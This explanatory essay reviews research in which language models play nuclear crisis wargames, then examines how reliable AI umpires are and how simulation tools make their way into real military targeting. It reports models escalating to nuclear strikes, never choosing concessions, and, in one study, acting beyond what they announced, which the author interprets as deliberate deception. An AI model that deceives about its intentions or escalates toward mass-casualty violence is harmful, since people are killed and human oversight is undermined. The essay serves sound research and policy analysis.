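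"Tactical use" covers every action worth 450 or more, so it seems to include a threat to destroy cities even if nobody had fired anything. Payne mentions three threats made before any nuclear use, so the share of games with an actual nuclear attack may be a little below 95%. The 14% for GPT-5.2 in the last column comes from two accidents, in which the model chose lower rungs, worth 725 and 950, and the accident rule raised both to 1,000. Gemini made the tournament's only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war.

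None of the models chose any of the eight concessions. Their mildest action was returning to the starting line, which made up 6.9% of all actions. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have made surrender unlearnable, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that under the rules, a concession usually loses territory. The scenarios also discouraged concessions. In one, the instructions said that three allies would reconsider their security commitments if the leader backed down. A model that took these rules and instructions into account would have avoided concessions even without a preference for war.

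Nuclear threats rarely worked, either. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. Announcements also didn't reliably predict actions. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but at higher levels its actions usually went further than its announcements. Payne interprets this as deliberate deception, citing Claude's written reasoning. The gap between announcements and actions is well documented, but Payne acknowledges that a model's written reasoning may not accurately describe how it reached its choice.

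### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns, and the other twelve had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. Its median peak on the escalation ladder rose from 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900. Claude's wins fell from six out of six without a deadline to two out of six with one.

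In one game, GPT-5.2 played a government that would fall if it lost. On turn 17 it announced that it would move nuclear weapons forward, and did so. On turn 18 it threatened to use nuclear weapons but launched only a conventional assault. On turn 19, with the deadline one turn away, it chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. An accident turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, partly because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it threatened.

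Payne concludes that a model can look restrained in one test and dangerous in another, which is a useful warning for anyone who tests models before using them. It is less clear that the deadline itself caused the change. The scenarios with a deadline also had different stakes, including a regime's survival, the fear of a first strike, and a race for minerals in which whoever held more territory at the end took everything. Payne says the design can't fully separate the effects of the deadline and the stakes. A known last turn also removes one reason for restraint, because the other side can't retaliate afterwards. People playing the same game for points might well behave similarly, but the study had no human players.

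### A crisis nobody had to win

League and Dawson (2026) expected to see the same thing in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* but at first did not. Their AI players led Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with a long and bitter border dispute. The players set their own goals and could write any move instead of picking from a list. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war.

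League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations. In a third test, the pair gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson made just a few runs of each version, so they only hypothesize that escalation depends on the game's objectives rather than on the model's disposition. They also say they don't know which of two differences from Payne's setup mattered, the missing goals or the free choice of moves. If players in their third test could still write their own moves, then a fixed list isn't necessary for nuclear escalation. It would take many more runs to show how often an objective has this effect, and whether a milder one, such as protecting the population, would have it too.

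### One decision at a time

A long game makes it hard to tell which instruction caused which move. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, instead asked eight models for one recommendation at a time. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, which also leads Thunderforge. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the stakes. Each model answered every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

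In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The combined share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers, and Claude never did.

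Part of the contrast with the tournament comes from how the two teams counted. Payne counted games, which averaged about 31 decisions each. If a model chose nuclear use in 2% of decisions, and each decision were independent, the chance of at least one nuclear strike in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47%. A low rate per decision can therefore produce a high rate per game, but 47% is still well below 95%, so the counting method does not explain the whole difference.

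Jensen and colleagues also found that all five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of prompts, a model gave a nuclear answer on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real policy, since many answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike had a smaller effect than the choice of country, at most about eight percentage points.

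Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, reduced the crisis to one decision in a board game. Alpha and Beta compete for a resource called oranium, and the model advises Alpha in the last round, after nine rounds that Touchent wrote in advance. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, so launching them wins the game immediately with no risk of retaliation. The instructions include the line "your leadership expects you to WIN" and don't mention civilians. In the three versions of the game, Alpha is losing badly, tied, or winning so comfortably that it doesn't need to launch.

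Touchent ran each version 30 times in each of four languages on nine models. GPT-5.2 launched every time in English, even when Alpha was already winning. Four other models launched in most runs in every language. The Claude models and Gemini Pro 3.1 launched less often, and their launch rates could differ greatly between languages. When the sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. When Alpha was already winning, the rates were 40% and 0%.

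To test whether the language of the question or of the reasoning mattered more, Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. When Alpha was already winning, the model launched in 93% of runs with both the question and the reasoning in English, 37% with an English question and Japanese reasoning, 80% with a Japanese question and English reasoning, and 7% with both in Japanese. The instruction to reason in English had itself raised the rate from 40% to 93%, so a sentence unrelated to war can greatly change the result.

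Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons contains more about their victims, and mentions *Godzilla* and the manga *Barefoot Gen* among the cultural works that may have shaped that writing. Fiction could influence a model's decisions this way, but the experiment didn't test whether it does. Hiroshima's name in Japanese appeared only once in 8,646 pieces of reasoning. French also brought Claude Sonnet's rate down to 0% when Alpha was winning, so that model's restraint wasn't specific to Japanese. Gemini's was, since French prompts produced a launch every time. Another Claude model translated the prompts, so small differences in wording may also have contributed to the results.

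### Pressure within an alliance

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) describes a game about American pressure on Denmark to give up Greenland. The game doesn't include nuclear weapons. Models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada for five rounds, choosing among eight actions each round. Four of these actions counted as escalation: a military show of force, economic pressure, aggressive public statements and threatening to leave an alliance.

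In the ordinary version, 10.7% of actions were escalatory. When the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility, the share rose to 28.6%, and all eight models became more escalatory. When the prompt stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future, the share was 10.9%.

Adl and Williams interpret the last figure as evidence that legal language can offset the effect of coercion, but the games with legal language had no coercive framing to offset. These games had almost the same result as the ordinary games, so legal language on its own may have done nothing. A fairer test would compare games with coercive framing alone to games with both coercive framing and legal language.

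A more basic problem is that a stand-in program, not a language model, apparently produced the moves in some of the games. Adl and Williams's own check classified 1,160 of the 3,615 games in the archive as mock runs of this kind. They dropped the Danish and Chinese games from their main analysis because none could be confirmed as real. However, the number of actions in their English sample matches the full set of 2,572 English games, which suggests that they kept the 317 English games their check had also marked as mock. These make up about 12% of the English set and make the exact percentages unreliable. They probably don't account for the whole rise under coercive framing, but Adl and Williams would need to repeat the analysis on the 2,185 games classified as real to show how large the rise was.

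### Tests of newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments. The Greenland game used some of the newest, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) publicly introduced the nuclear benchmark only on 3 December, and the eight models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. No published paper seems to have tested GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 in a comparable crisis.

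*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test from November, covers a more recent generation of models. Fitoussi asked each model to lead a country whose enemy was about to kill 1,000 of its civilians. The model could prevent the attack only with a strike that would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 runs when those civilians were Chinese or Iranian, 13 when they were French and none when they were American. The pattern was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and absent in Claude Opus 5.5.

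This is a blog post about one invented dilemma, and it is more a measure of how a model weighs lives than of whether it escalates. Its result fits Jensen and colleagues' finding that the names of the countries matter, which the tests with invented countries could not detect. It also shows that models released under the same name and version number can behave differently, so a result for an older Claude or GPT is weak evidence about the current ones.

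### Why the models escalate

Researchers have offered several explanations. Panda and Reddie suggest that the training text is a plausible cause, though they haven't tested this. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and there is much less writing on how to end a nuclear war or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and the doubts that officials express in private rarely reach the internet. A model trained on public text would therefore learn an unusually aggressive version of how leaders think. Panda and Reddie recommend that strategists write more about restraint, partly for future models to read.

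League and Dawson point to the objective instead. The menu of actions could also matter, since a list that includes ten nuclear options may make using one seem normal. Another possible factor is preference training, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. Payne argues that this training made GPT-5.2 restrained by default and that deadline pressure overcame the restraint. Panda and Reddie describe Payne as suggesting that the training makes models more prone to escalate, which is closer to the opposite of what Payne argues.

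GPT-5.2 took part in three of the experiments, which helps to narrow this down:

| Test | What counted as success | Options | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Nothing specified | 5 | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, open-ended games | Gaining territory | 30 | 17% of appearances |
| Payne, games with a deadline | Gaining territory before time ran out | 30 | 100% of appearances |
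| Touchent, in English | Winning, which a launch guaranteed | 11 | 100% of answers |

The same model presumably had the same training in each test, so neither its training text nor its preference training can explain why the rates differ between rows. The number of options doesn't explain it either, because the rate changed completely between Payne's two kinds of game while the options stayed the same. The tests further down the table rewarded a nuclear strike more strongly, which supports League and Dawson. However, the tests also differed in other ways, and the first and last rows count single answers while the middle ones count whole games.

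Training may better explain why models behave differently in the same test. GLM chose nuclear options almost three times as often as ERNIE on the same questions, and Touchent's hesitant models faced the same rewards as GPT-5.2. The objective may determine whether a model has a reason to escalate, and training how readily it acts on that reason.

Each explanation can be tested. If the training text is responsible, models should lean towards coercion even when given no goal, and training them on different text should change their choices. League and Dawson's first two tests count against the first prediction, while Touchent's language results are at least consistent with the second. If the objective is responsible, removing it should bring back the peaceful outcomes regardless of which actions are listed.

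If the menu of moves causes escalation, letting models choose their moves freely should reduce it, even when a player has to win. In a small related check, Jensen and colleagues added a "None of the above" option to a sample of their questions and let the models write their own recommendation. The models chose that option in 12 of 64 answers in the escalation scenarios. Across all topics, they wrote 40 alternatives. Most of these resembled a listed option, and only one had any nuclear element. The menu therefore seems to have had a modest effect in that test, but it could matter more in a long game.

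If preference training affects escalation, a model should behave differently before and after it. GPT-4-Base had not had this training, and its violent behaviour in 2024 simulations suggests that the training usually restrains models. But models without it also follow instructions badly, so some of their apparent aggression may be confusion.

In *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) adds another possible source of escalation, which he calls "escalation-through-adjudication". A language model acting as umpire could make a crisis worse through the events it invents, even if the players are cautious. This can't explain Payne's results, because a fixed formula decided the outcome of each turn, but it could have contributed to escalation in the experiments by Rivera and colleagues, where a model wrote the consequences.

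An experiment to separate the effect of a stated objective from that of a menu of moves would use the same crisis, the same models and a fixed rule for working out results. In half of the games, one side would have the goal of settling the dispute on its terms. Within each half, some players would choose moves from a list and others would write their own. Running all four combinations with and without points for territory would show whether the scoring matters separately from the stated goal. Around 40 games of each of the eight versions, or about 320 in total, would usually be enough to tell a nuclear-use rate of 50% from one of 80%. That is far fewer games than Adl and Williams collected. The hard part would be rating the moves players wrote on the same scale as the listed ones without letting a language model do it unchecked.

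Testing the effect of the training text is more expensive because it requires training models. A researcher could take three copies of one openly available model and train each a little further, one on deterrence theory, another on accounts of how crises ended peacefully, and the third on the same amount of unrelated text. If the copies then behaved differently in the same game, the result would directly support Panda and Reddie's explanation.

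Stories about hostile machines, another kind of training text, suggest a different prediction. A model that had learned from fiction how an AI behaves in a war should escalate more when told that it is an AI in command than when told that it is a human president. The models in Payne's game played human leaders, so those results provide little evidence for or against this prediction. A simple first test would be to change only the line of the instructions that assigns the role.

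In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small language models, with 6.9 billion parameters each, on different amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. More text about bad behaviour made the models choose harmful actions more often in test questions. More text about good behaviour cut the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 9%, and some of the effect survived later training. Training text about AI can therefore affect how a model acts. But the team used text generated for the experiment instead of existing novels and film scripts, and the test questions weren't wargames, so it is still unknown how much, if at all, *The Terminator* affects a model's choices in a nuclear crisis.

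## What a wargame played by machines can tell a planner

Suppose a defence ministry wants to know how Beijing would respond to a blockade, and its analysts have language models play out the crisis a thousand times. The analysts can calculate precisely how often each response occurred, but wargamers disagree about whether those percentages would describe Chinese leaders at all, or only the language models.

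### Data about people and data about models

Panda and Reddie argue that analysts can learn only about the models from such games. No two states have fought a nuclear war, so strategists put people in an imagined one and watch how they reason. The players bring professional habits and a tolerance for risk that they might never mention in an interview. Much of what analysts learn comes from the discussion afterwards, when a player explains why she ignored an intelligence report or how a colleague talked her out of a strike. A model can also write an explanation, but, as Payne acknowledges, that explanation may be inaccurate.

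*New Methods for Strategic Analysis* (Levin and Builder, 1982) made an early case for machine players. It described RAND's automated players as a way to make the reasons for each move explicit and reproducible, so that analysts could argue about them. This was possible because the programs followed written rules. Language models can play a much wider range of games, but they lack this advantage.

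Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever play a matrix game as an expert does. In a matrix game, players argue for what their actions would achieve and an umpire decides. Human players bring grudges and favourites, play as if a country's survival were at stake, and forget things. The Chinese team limited its simulated commander's memory to account for forgetting, but Cohen argues that nobody really knows the pattern of what people forget.

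Cohen adds that even a model that mirrored human decision-making wouldn't capture how weird people are, alone or together. Group behaviour matters because governments usually decide in groups. Three advisers who each favour a limited strike might talk one another out of it, or into a larger one. A program that perfectly predicted each adviser's private opinion would still miss the effect of their discussion.

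Human games have a similar weakness, because the players usually stand in for somebody else. *Wargaming Needs AI. The Department of War Isn't Ready*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, opens with an imagined Pentagon game whose organisers invited generals and undersecretaries but got their substitutes. An American analyst who plays a member of China's Politburo knows it mostly from reading, as a language model does. League and Dawson point out that games also push people to act when real leaders might wait. They want to judge AI players against human players rather than against perfection.

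League and Dawson accept that games between models mainly show how models behave, but they think planners may need to know this. If an adversary's staff consults a language model, the model's habits become part of the adversary's behaviour. They would therefore define wargaming as the study of whoever makes the decisions, including teams of people and machines. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from George Mason University, describes a game with the similarly modest aim of evaluating an AI as an adversary. The AI played Russia against a NATO team in the Arctic. It had to produce a single national decision each turn and weigh its objectives against the risk of escalation.

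### Two games at RAND

If the players' sense of the stakes matters as much as Cohen thinks, a game that makes them feel the stakes should end differently from one that doesn't. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) compares two games that RAND's staff played in the mid-1950s, both called the Cold War Game.

RAND's mathematicians designed one of these wargames. Between them, the players ran 19 countries with simple economies, and a table listed the effects of a hydrogen bomb. The target of a first strike typically lost half its capital and 30% of its population. In one game, the United States and the Soviet Union bombed each other in their early moves, and the player who ran an invented Middle East then occupied both. The final round also ended in atomic war.

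The social scientists thought this was absurd and responded with the political games described earlier, in which specialists played governments without a fixed list of moves. A committee called Nature added famines, popular unrest and the deaths of important people. The specialists played four times in 1955 and 1956, the last time for a month with three American diplomats. Nobody used a nuclear weapon. W. P. Davison of RAND recalled that people who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious in the games as the officials they had criticised.

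Emery argues that realism made these players feel responsible, while abstraction let the mathematicians drop bombs casually. He acknowledges that the mathematicians may instead have been uncommitted to the game or testing its limits. The two games also had different players and rules, and each was run only a few times. Even so, the contrast resembles the one League and Dawson later found between games that models played with a set objective and games they played without one. Part of the escalation may come from the game's design, whether people or models are playing.

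The social scientists' format spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Emery cites Reid Pauly's study of 26 political-military games from 1958 to 1972, in which players used nuclear weapons only twice. Nuclear use was near-universal in Payne's tournament, but the scenarios and rules differ too much to attribute the whole difference to the models.

Language model researchers have sometimes cited Emery for a different claim. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, write that Emery showed computer-assisted wargaming can produce more rational play "but also more nuclear use". A policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, says that a 2021 study, apparently Emery's, linked nuclear use to heavy computer automation. But people played both RAND games by hand (the mathematicians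 used chips and a pegboard), and RAND's computer-based games came later. The study is therefore evidence about how abstraction affects nuclear use, not about how computers affect it.

### What a thousand runs can fix

Wargames with human players are expensive. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), by the wargaming practitioner James Moorhouse, says that a sponsor normally gets one or two runs with one group of players. If the second run ends differently, nobody can tell whether the changed scenario or a tired player caused the difference. Software can play the game thousands of times, and an analyst can change one condition while keeping the rest the same.

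More runs reduce the error that comes from chance, but not an error that every run shares. If a model's rate of choosing some action differs from the human rate by a bias b, the typical error of an estimate from n games is

√( b² + p(1 − p) ÷ n ),

where p is the rate at which the players in those games choose the action. Suppose, with made-up figures, that human leaders would fire on a blockading ship in 30% of crises and the model does so in 50%. The bias is then 20 percentage points.

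| Games played | Error from chance | Error from bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by the model | 15.8 | 20 | 25.5 |
| 100 by the model | 5.0 | 20 | 20.6 |
| 1,000 by the model | 1.6 | 20 | 20.1 |
| 10,000 by the model | 0.5 | 20 | 20.0 |
| 2 by people | 32.4 | 0 | 32.4 |
| 6 by people | 18.7 | 0 | 18.7 |

The errors are in percentage points. A hundred machine games have a smaller error here than two human games, but six human games have a smaller error than any number of machine games. The zero bias for people is generous, since it assumes that the players behave just like the leaders they represent. In practice the planner doesn't know the bias, and after 10,000 runs sees only an estimate that barely changes. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak repeatedly with the butcher's thumb on the scale. An essay in War on the Rocks calls the attraction of such numbers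 "false precision" and argues that more of it wouldn't improve most wargames.

Averaging several different models helps to the extent that their errors differ. Models trained on much the same text probably share some of them.

The best argument for machine games is that they can measure differences between versions of a game. If the model fires 20 percentage points too often both with a deadline and without one, subtracting one rate from the other removes the bias. A thousand runs of each version would then measure the effect of the deadline very well.

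This fails if the bias changes along with the condition. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games in which the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. It seemed to be repeating history. An analyst who doubled the size of the Russian army would probably have found that it made no difference, and more runs would only have made the wrong answer look more certain. League and Dawson propose checking models against game-theory solutions, historical cases and human players, though none of these provides real decisions from a nuclear war.

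Shared errors also occur in games that use no language model during play. *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times?* (Chretien, 2026) describes turning a board game about military supply into a program, with an AI system helping to write the code. The first version measured supply lines as straight lines, so convoys could in effect drive through mountains. That mistake would have been in all 1,000 campaigns. Chretien, a retired US Army officer, found such errors by looking for results that made no sense and tracing them back to a rule. He ran the campaigns to test the game's design and doesn't present the win rates as a forecast of a real war.

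### Whether a model gives the same answer twice

Random variation is less of a problem in a thousand games than in a single piece of advice, because a commander who asks once gets only one of the possible answers. Shrivastava and colleagues measured this variation by giving five models, all now out of date, a crisis in the Taiwan Strait and asking each for open-ended advice to the president. In each simulation, they collected 20 answers to the same prompt and compared all 190 pairs.

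Their score uses another language model to compare the meaning of two texts. It is 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. In the team's calibration tests, replacing words with synonyms gave an average of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or higher as a real difference in meaning. All five models' answers varied by more than rewording could explain, and some pairs recommended courses of action with almost nothing in common.

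The team then turned off the random element in how models pick words and asked the same question in different wording. For most of the models, rewording could change the advice more than the random element had. This result is more worrying because an analyst who runs one prompt a thousand times will never see that variation. The team did not compare the models with human advisers, who would also disagree with one another. The low agreement between repeated answers in the 2026 nuclear benchmark suggests that newer models are still inconsistent.

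An umpire's consistency matters even more, since its rulings affect every player. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, tested umpire consistency on nine games about the aftermath of an AI security incident. The method of ruling came from wargaming, though the scenario wasn't military. Each of 378 scripted actions came with a claimed chance of success. The umpire turned that claim into a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die decided whether the action succeeded. Epstein kept every die roll the same and changed only the umpire.

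In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the player's arguments added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, free to set its own target, chose 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed on the same roll.

Epstein then had each AI umpire rule on the same actions again. Anthropic's Opus 5 changed 2.9% of outcomes the second time when it could only adjust the rulebook's numbers, and 15.9% when it set the target itself. Gemini's figures were 6.1% and 13.5%. Switching models changed outcomes only about three percentage points more often than rerunning the same model did, so the umpire's freedom mattered more than the choice of model.

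A panel of four models changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. These changes mostly cancelled out, so the total number of successes rose only from 271 to 279, and anyone who checked only the total would have missed most of them. The panel members could also answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. The amount of disagreement within the panel did not indicate which rulings were fragile.

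These changes affected the games' conclusions. One published finding depended on 15 rulings, and its count changed whenever Epstein reran a judge. Another depended on 190 rulings and changed in only one game, on one of the reruns. Before trusting any result from an AI-refereed game, a planner can ask how many rulings it depends on.

Epstein measured only stability, since there were no correct rulings or human umpires to compare with. The results support tying a language model to fixed rules or a combat simulation, as some military tools do. But fixed rules can be consistently wrong, as Chretien's straight supply lines were.

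### Five failure modes and a safety case

*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 studies of AI in wargames and calls for more research on safety and on explaining what the models do. Matlin's 2026 position paper, *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, names five ways these games can fail.

Decision laundering means presenting a choice that people have made as the result of neutral analysis. Suppose a staff that already wants a blockade tries several prompts, keeps the one in which the blockade succeeds in 70% of games, and gives the minister that figure. The minister can then say that the analysis favoured a blockade, and nobody has to defend the decision. The same can happen in games played by people. In a well-known account of Japan's rehearsal for the Battle of Midway in 1942, Admiral Ugaki overruled an umpire who had ruled that two Japanese carriers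 were sunk.

Adjudication opacity means that nobody can establish why the umpire ruled as it did. Suppose a model reports that a convoy has lost six of its ten ships. The players will want to know whether submarines or mines sank them, and whether more escorts would have helped. The model will produce a reason, but possibly one made up after the ruling. A printed table of losses is cruder, but any player can look up the row that gave the result.

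Role collapse occurs when a model stops keeping the roles in a game separate. If one model plays both presidents and the umpire, the Red president may start to reason like the Western analysts who wrote much of the training text, and make a concession that the real president never would. The transcript still looks like a negotiation between two governments, even though both sides share the same outlook.

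Adjudication can cause escalation in a wargame. For example, two navies might keep their distance until the umpire invents a collision that kills 40 sailors. Both governments then have to respond to something neither of them did. An analyst who counts only the violent moves on the next turn will blame the players for the escalation.

The remaining failure is a lack of strategic imagination. Models repeat familiar moves and miss new ones, as they did in the Napoleonic games. A planner who has seen 10,000 games without a surprise attack could easily conclude that the enemy cannot make one. Agents that learn by self-play are less prone to this failure, at least within the limits of their simulator.

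Matlin's remedy is an auditable safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting, backed by evidence that someone outside the project can check. Operators of railways and nuclear plants have long had to write safety cases. For an AI umpire in a staff exercise, the evidence might include the exact model and prompts, the log of rulings, the share of rulings that change on a second run, and the name of the person who can overrule the umpire. Epstein proposes routinely publishing much of the same information.

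A safety case couldn't show that a model predicts how leaders behave in a nuclear war, because there is nothing to test the prediction against, but it could show that a narrower use is reasonable. It would also make decision laundering harder, since the log would include the rejected prompts.

### Uses that critics and supporters accept

Panda and Reddie object to models as replacements for human players but see many other uses for them. Before a game, a model can draft the scenario, prepare answers to questions the players are likely to ask, and check the story for contradictions. During play, it can suggest how an enemy might respond or help the umpires judge an unusual move. Afterwards, it can search hundreds of pages of notes for moments when players' stated reasons didn't match their actions. League and Dawson agree with all of this.

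Teaching is another fairly safe use. At the US Army War College, faculty review the model's rulings, and an instructor who catches a bad one can use it for discussion. War Room reports that stricter games had given mixed results there, and that their rules can take up so much attention that little is left for learning.

A commentary in Defense One (2025) suggests judging uses of AI in wargaming by whether anyone can cross-check the result. This is possible when AI runs many variations of a well-understood game on a familiar subject, or designs a new game about a familiar subject. The risk grows when the question is unfamiliar, and it is greatest when the game is also new, because nobody has a good idea of what a wrong answer would look like. Yet planners often want help most with unfamiliar questions.

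Moorhouse suggests that analysts run many quick AI games to explore the options, then hold a few human games on the branches that matter most. The models' lack of imagination could keep an important branch off the list, so it would be sensible to let people choose some branches without seeing the machine results. Moorhouse also warns that building the game was rarely what slowed a project down. Agreeing on the question with the sponsor, getting the right people into the room and waiting for someone to act on the report usually took longer.

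## How a simulation tool becomes part of real operations, and the rules that apply

Wargaming software that predicts foreign leaders' behavior poorly can still affect a war if the headquarters running the fighting uses it. For example, a staff might use a program in exercises to rank targets on a simulated map, then connect it to drone video and radar when a real war starts. If the program suggests more targets than the staff can study, and its suggestions are usually good, the approving officer may read only the summary after a few weeks. The program's suggestions would then determine in practice what gets attacked, although nobody decided that they should. There is some evidence for each of these steps, but no publicly known case of one wargaming tool going through all of them.

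### From exercise to live data

Moving a program from an exercise to a war can be technically easy. A planning program reads a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a time. Either a combat simulation or real sensors can produce that list, and if both use the same format, engineers only have to change the source. But the real data will contain different errors. A simulated list won't label a school bus as a missile launcher unless the simulator's designers build in that error, and a staff that has practised only with simulated lists has had little chance to learn to catch such mistakes.

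The best-documented example is Project Maven, the US military's main AI system for analysing surveillance images. In 2024, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University described how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its use of Maven through the Scarlet Dragon series of exercises. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg the same year that a year of digital exercises had made the switch to real operations fairly smooth. Maven helped narrow down the targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February 2024.

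However, Maven began as a tool for real drone video, not as a wargame. Moore also described testing software that was closer to a planning tool. It recommended an order of attack and a weapon for each target, but often did worse than people. So in 2024, software that finds objects was further along in operational use than software that recommends plans. There is no public evidence that anyone has used Snow Globe, GenWar or the dogfighting agents on live targets.

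Language models have since spread through the same networks. Anthropic's Claude has been available on classified US systems since 2024 through the software company Palantir. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) ordered that leading models be available to its three million personnel "at all classification levels". The department says GenAI.mil, which provides the models, offers Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok at Impact Level 5 and above. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, and secret material needs a higher level.

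The US military has confirmed only that it used "advanced AI tools" in the 2026 conflict with Iran and that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But the Washington Post reported in March that Maven, with Claude built into it, had suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. If that report is right, a language model has already been used in a war for much of what planning tools do in exercises.

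The main safeguard at this stage is testing. Software also needs an "authorization to operate", an official's decision that it is secure enough for a military network, but this authorization protects more against hacking than against bad advice. The January strategy treats both testing and authorization as possible "blockers". It creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law, and it sets a goal of having new models in use within 30 days of their public release. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

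### More advice than a staff can check

The share of recommendations that a staff can check properly is at most

60r ÷ (n × t),

where r is the number of reviewers, n is the number of recommendations per hour, and t is the number of minutes a proper check takes. With made-up figures, six reviewers who need 15 minutes per target can check 24 an hour. If the software suggests 80, they can check 30% of them. They can let the rest wait, cut each check to four and a half minutes, or approve some targets unseen.

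Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, and that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell that needed about 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. At the rate the corps aimed for, 20 people sharing the decisions equally would each have 72 seconds per decision. Officers at the US Army's staff college spent about a minute on rulings that most people would need more than three minutes to read.

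The most serious allegation concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to check each target independently. The testimony of six insiders is substantial evidence, but no independent investigator has had access to the system's records.

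Overload is avoidable. The American strikes of February 2024 came five days after the drone attack that prompted them, so commanders had time to review the list of targets. Software can also reduce the work by discarding poor candidates or flagging a hospital near a target. The simplest safeguard would be to stop the software from suggesting targets faster than the staff can check them, but commanders would lose much of the speed they bought it for.

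### Why people defer to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, tested it in 2024 with a simulated drone task. Participants briefly saw images of possible targets and judged whether each was an enemy. A robot then gave an opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, people changed their minds about two-thirds of the time, and their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to roughly 50%.

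Those participants weren't soldiers, and neither were the 9,000 adults in nine countries whom Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked to identify aircraft with help from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew nothing about AI were slightly wary of its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. A short introductory course could therefore make a staff officer defer to AI more than no course would.

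Evidence from officers is thinner and more mixed. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval war colleges and found that they could approve of AI-enabled weapons they said they didn't trust. Officers' stated distrust of AI may therefore do little to stop them from relying on it in a headquarters. But the officers at the staff college repeatedly corrected their model, and the planners at Nellis still expected to finish the AI's plans themselves. Both groups had time and were not under fire.

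The clearest cases from war involve a weapon rather than a planning tool. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its crews had been trained to trust the software. People also make fatal mistakes when a machine's data is correct. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after reporting that it was descending towards them, although the ship's own system had recorded it climbing.

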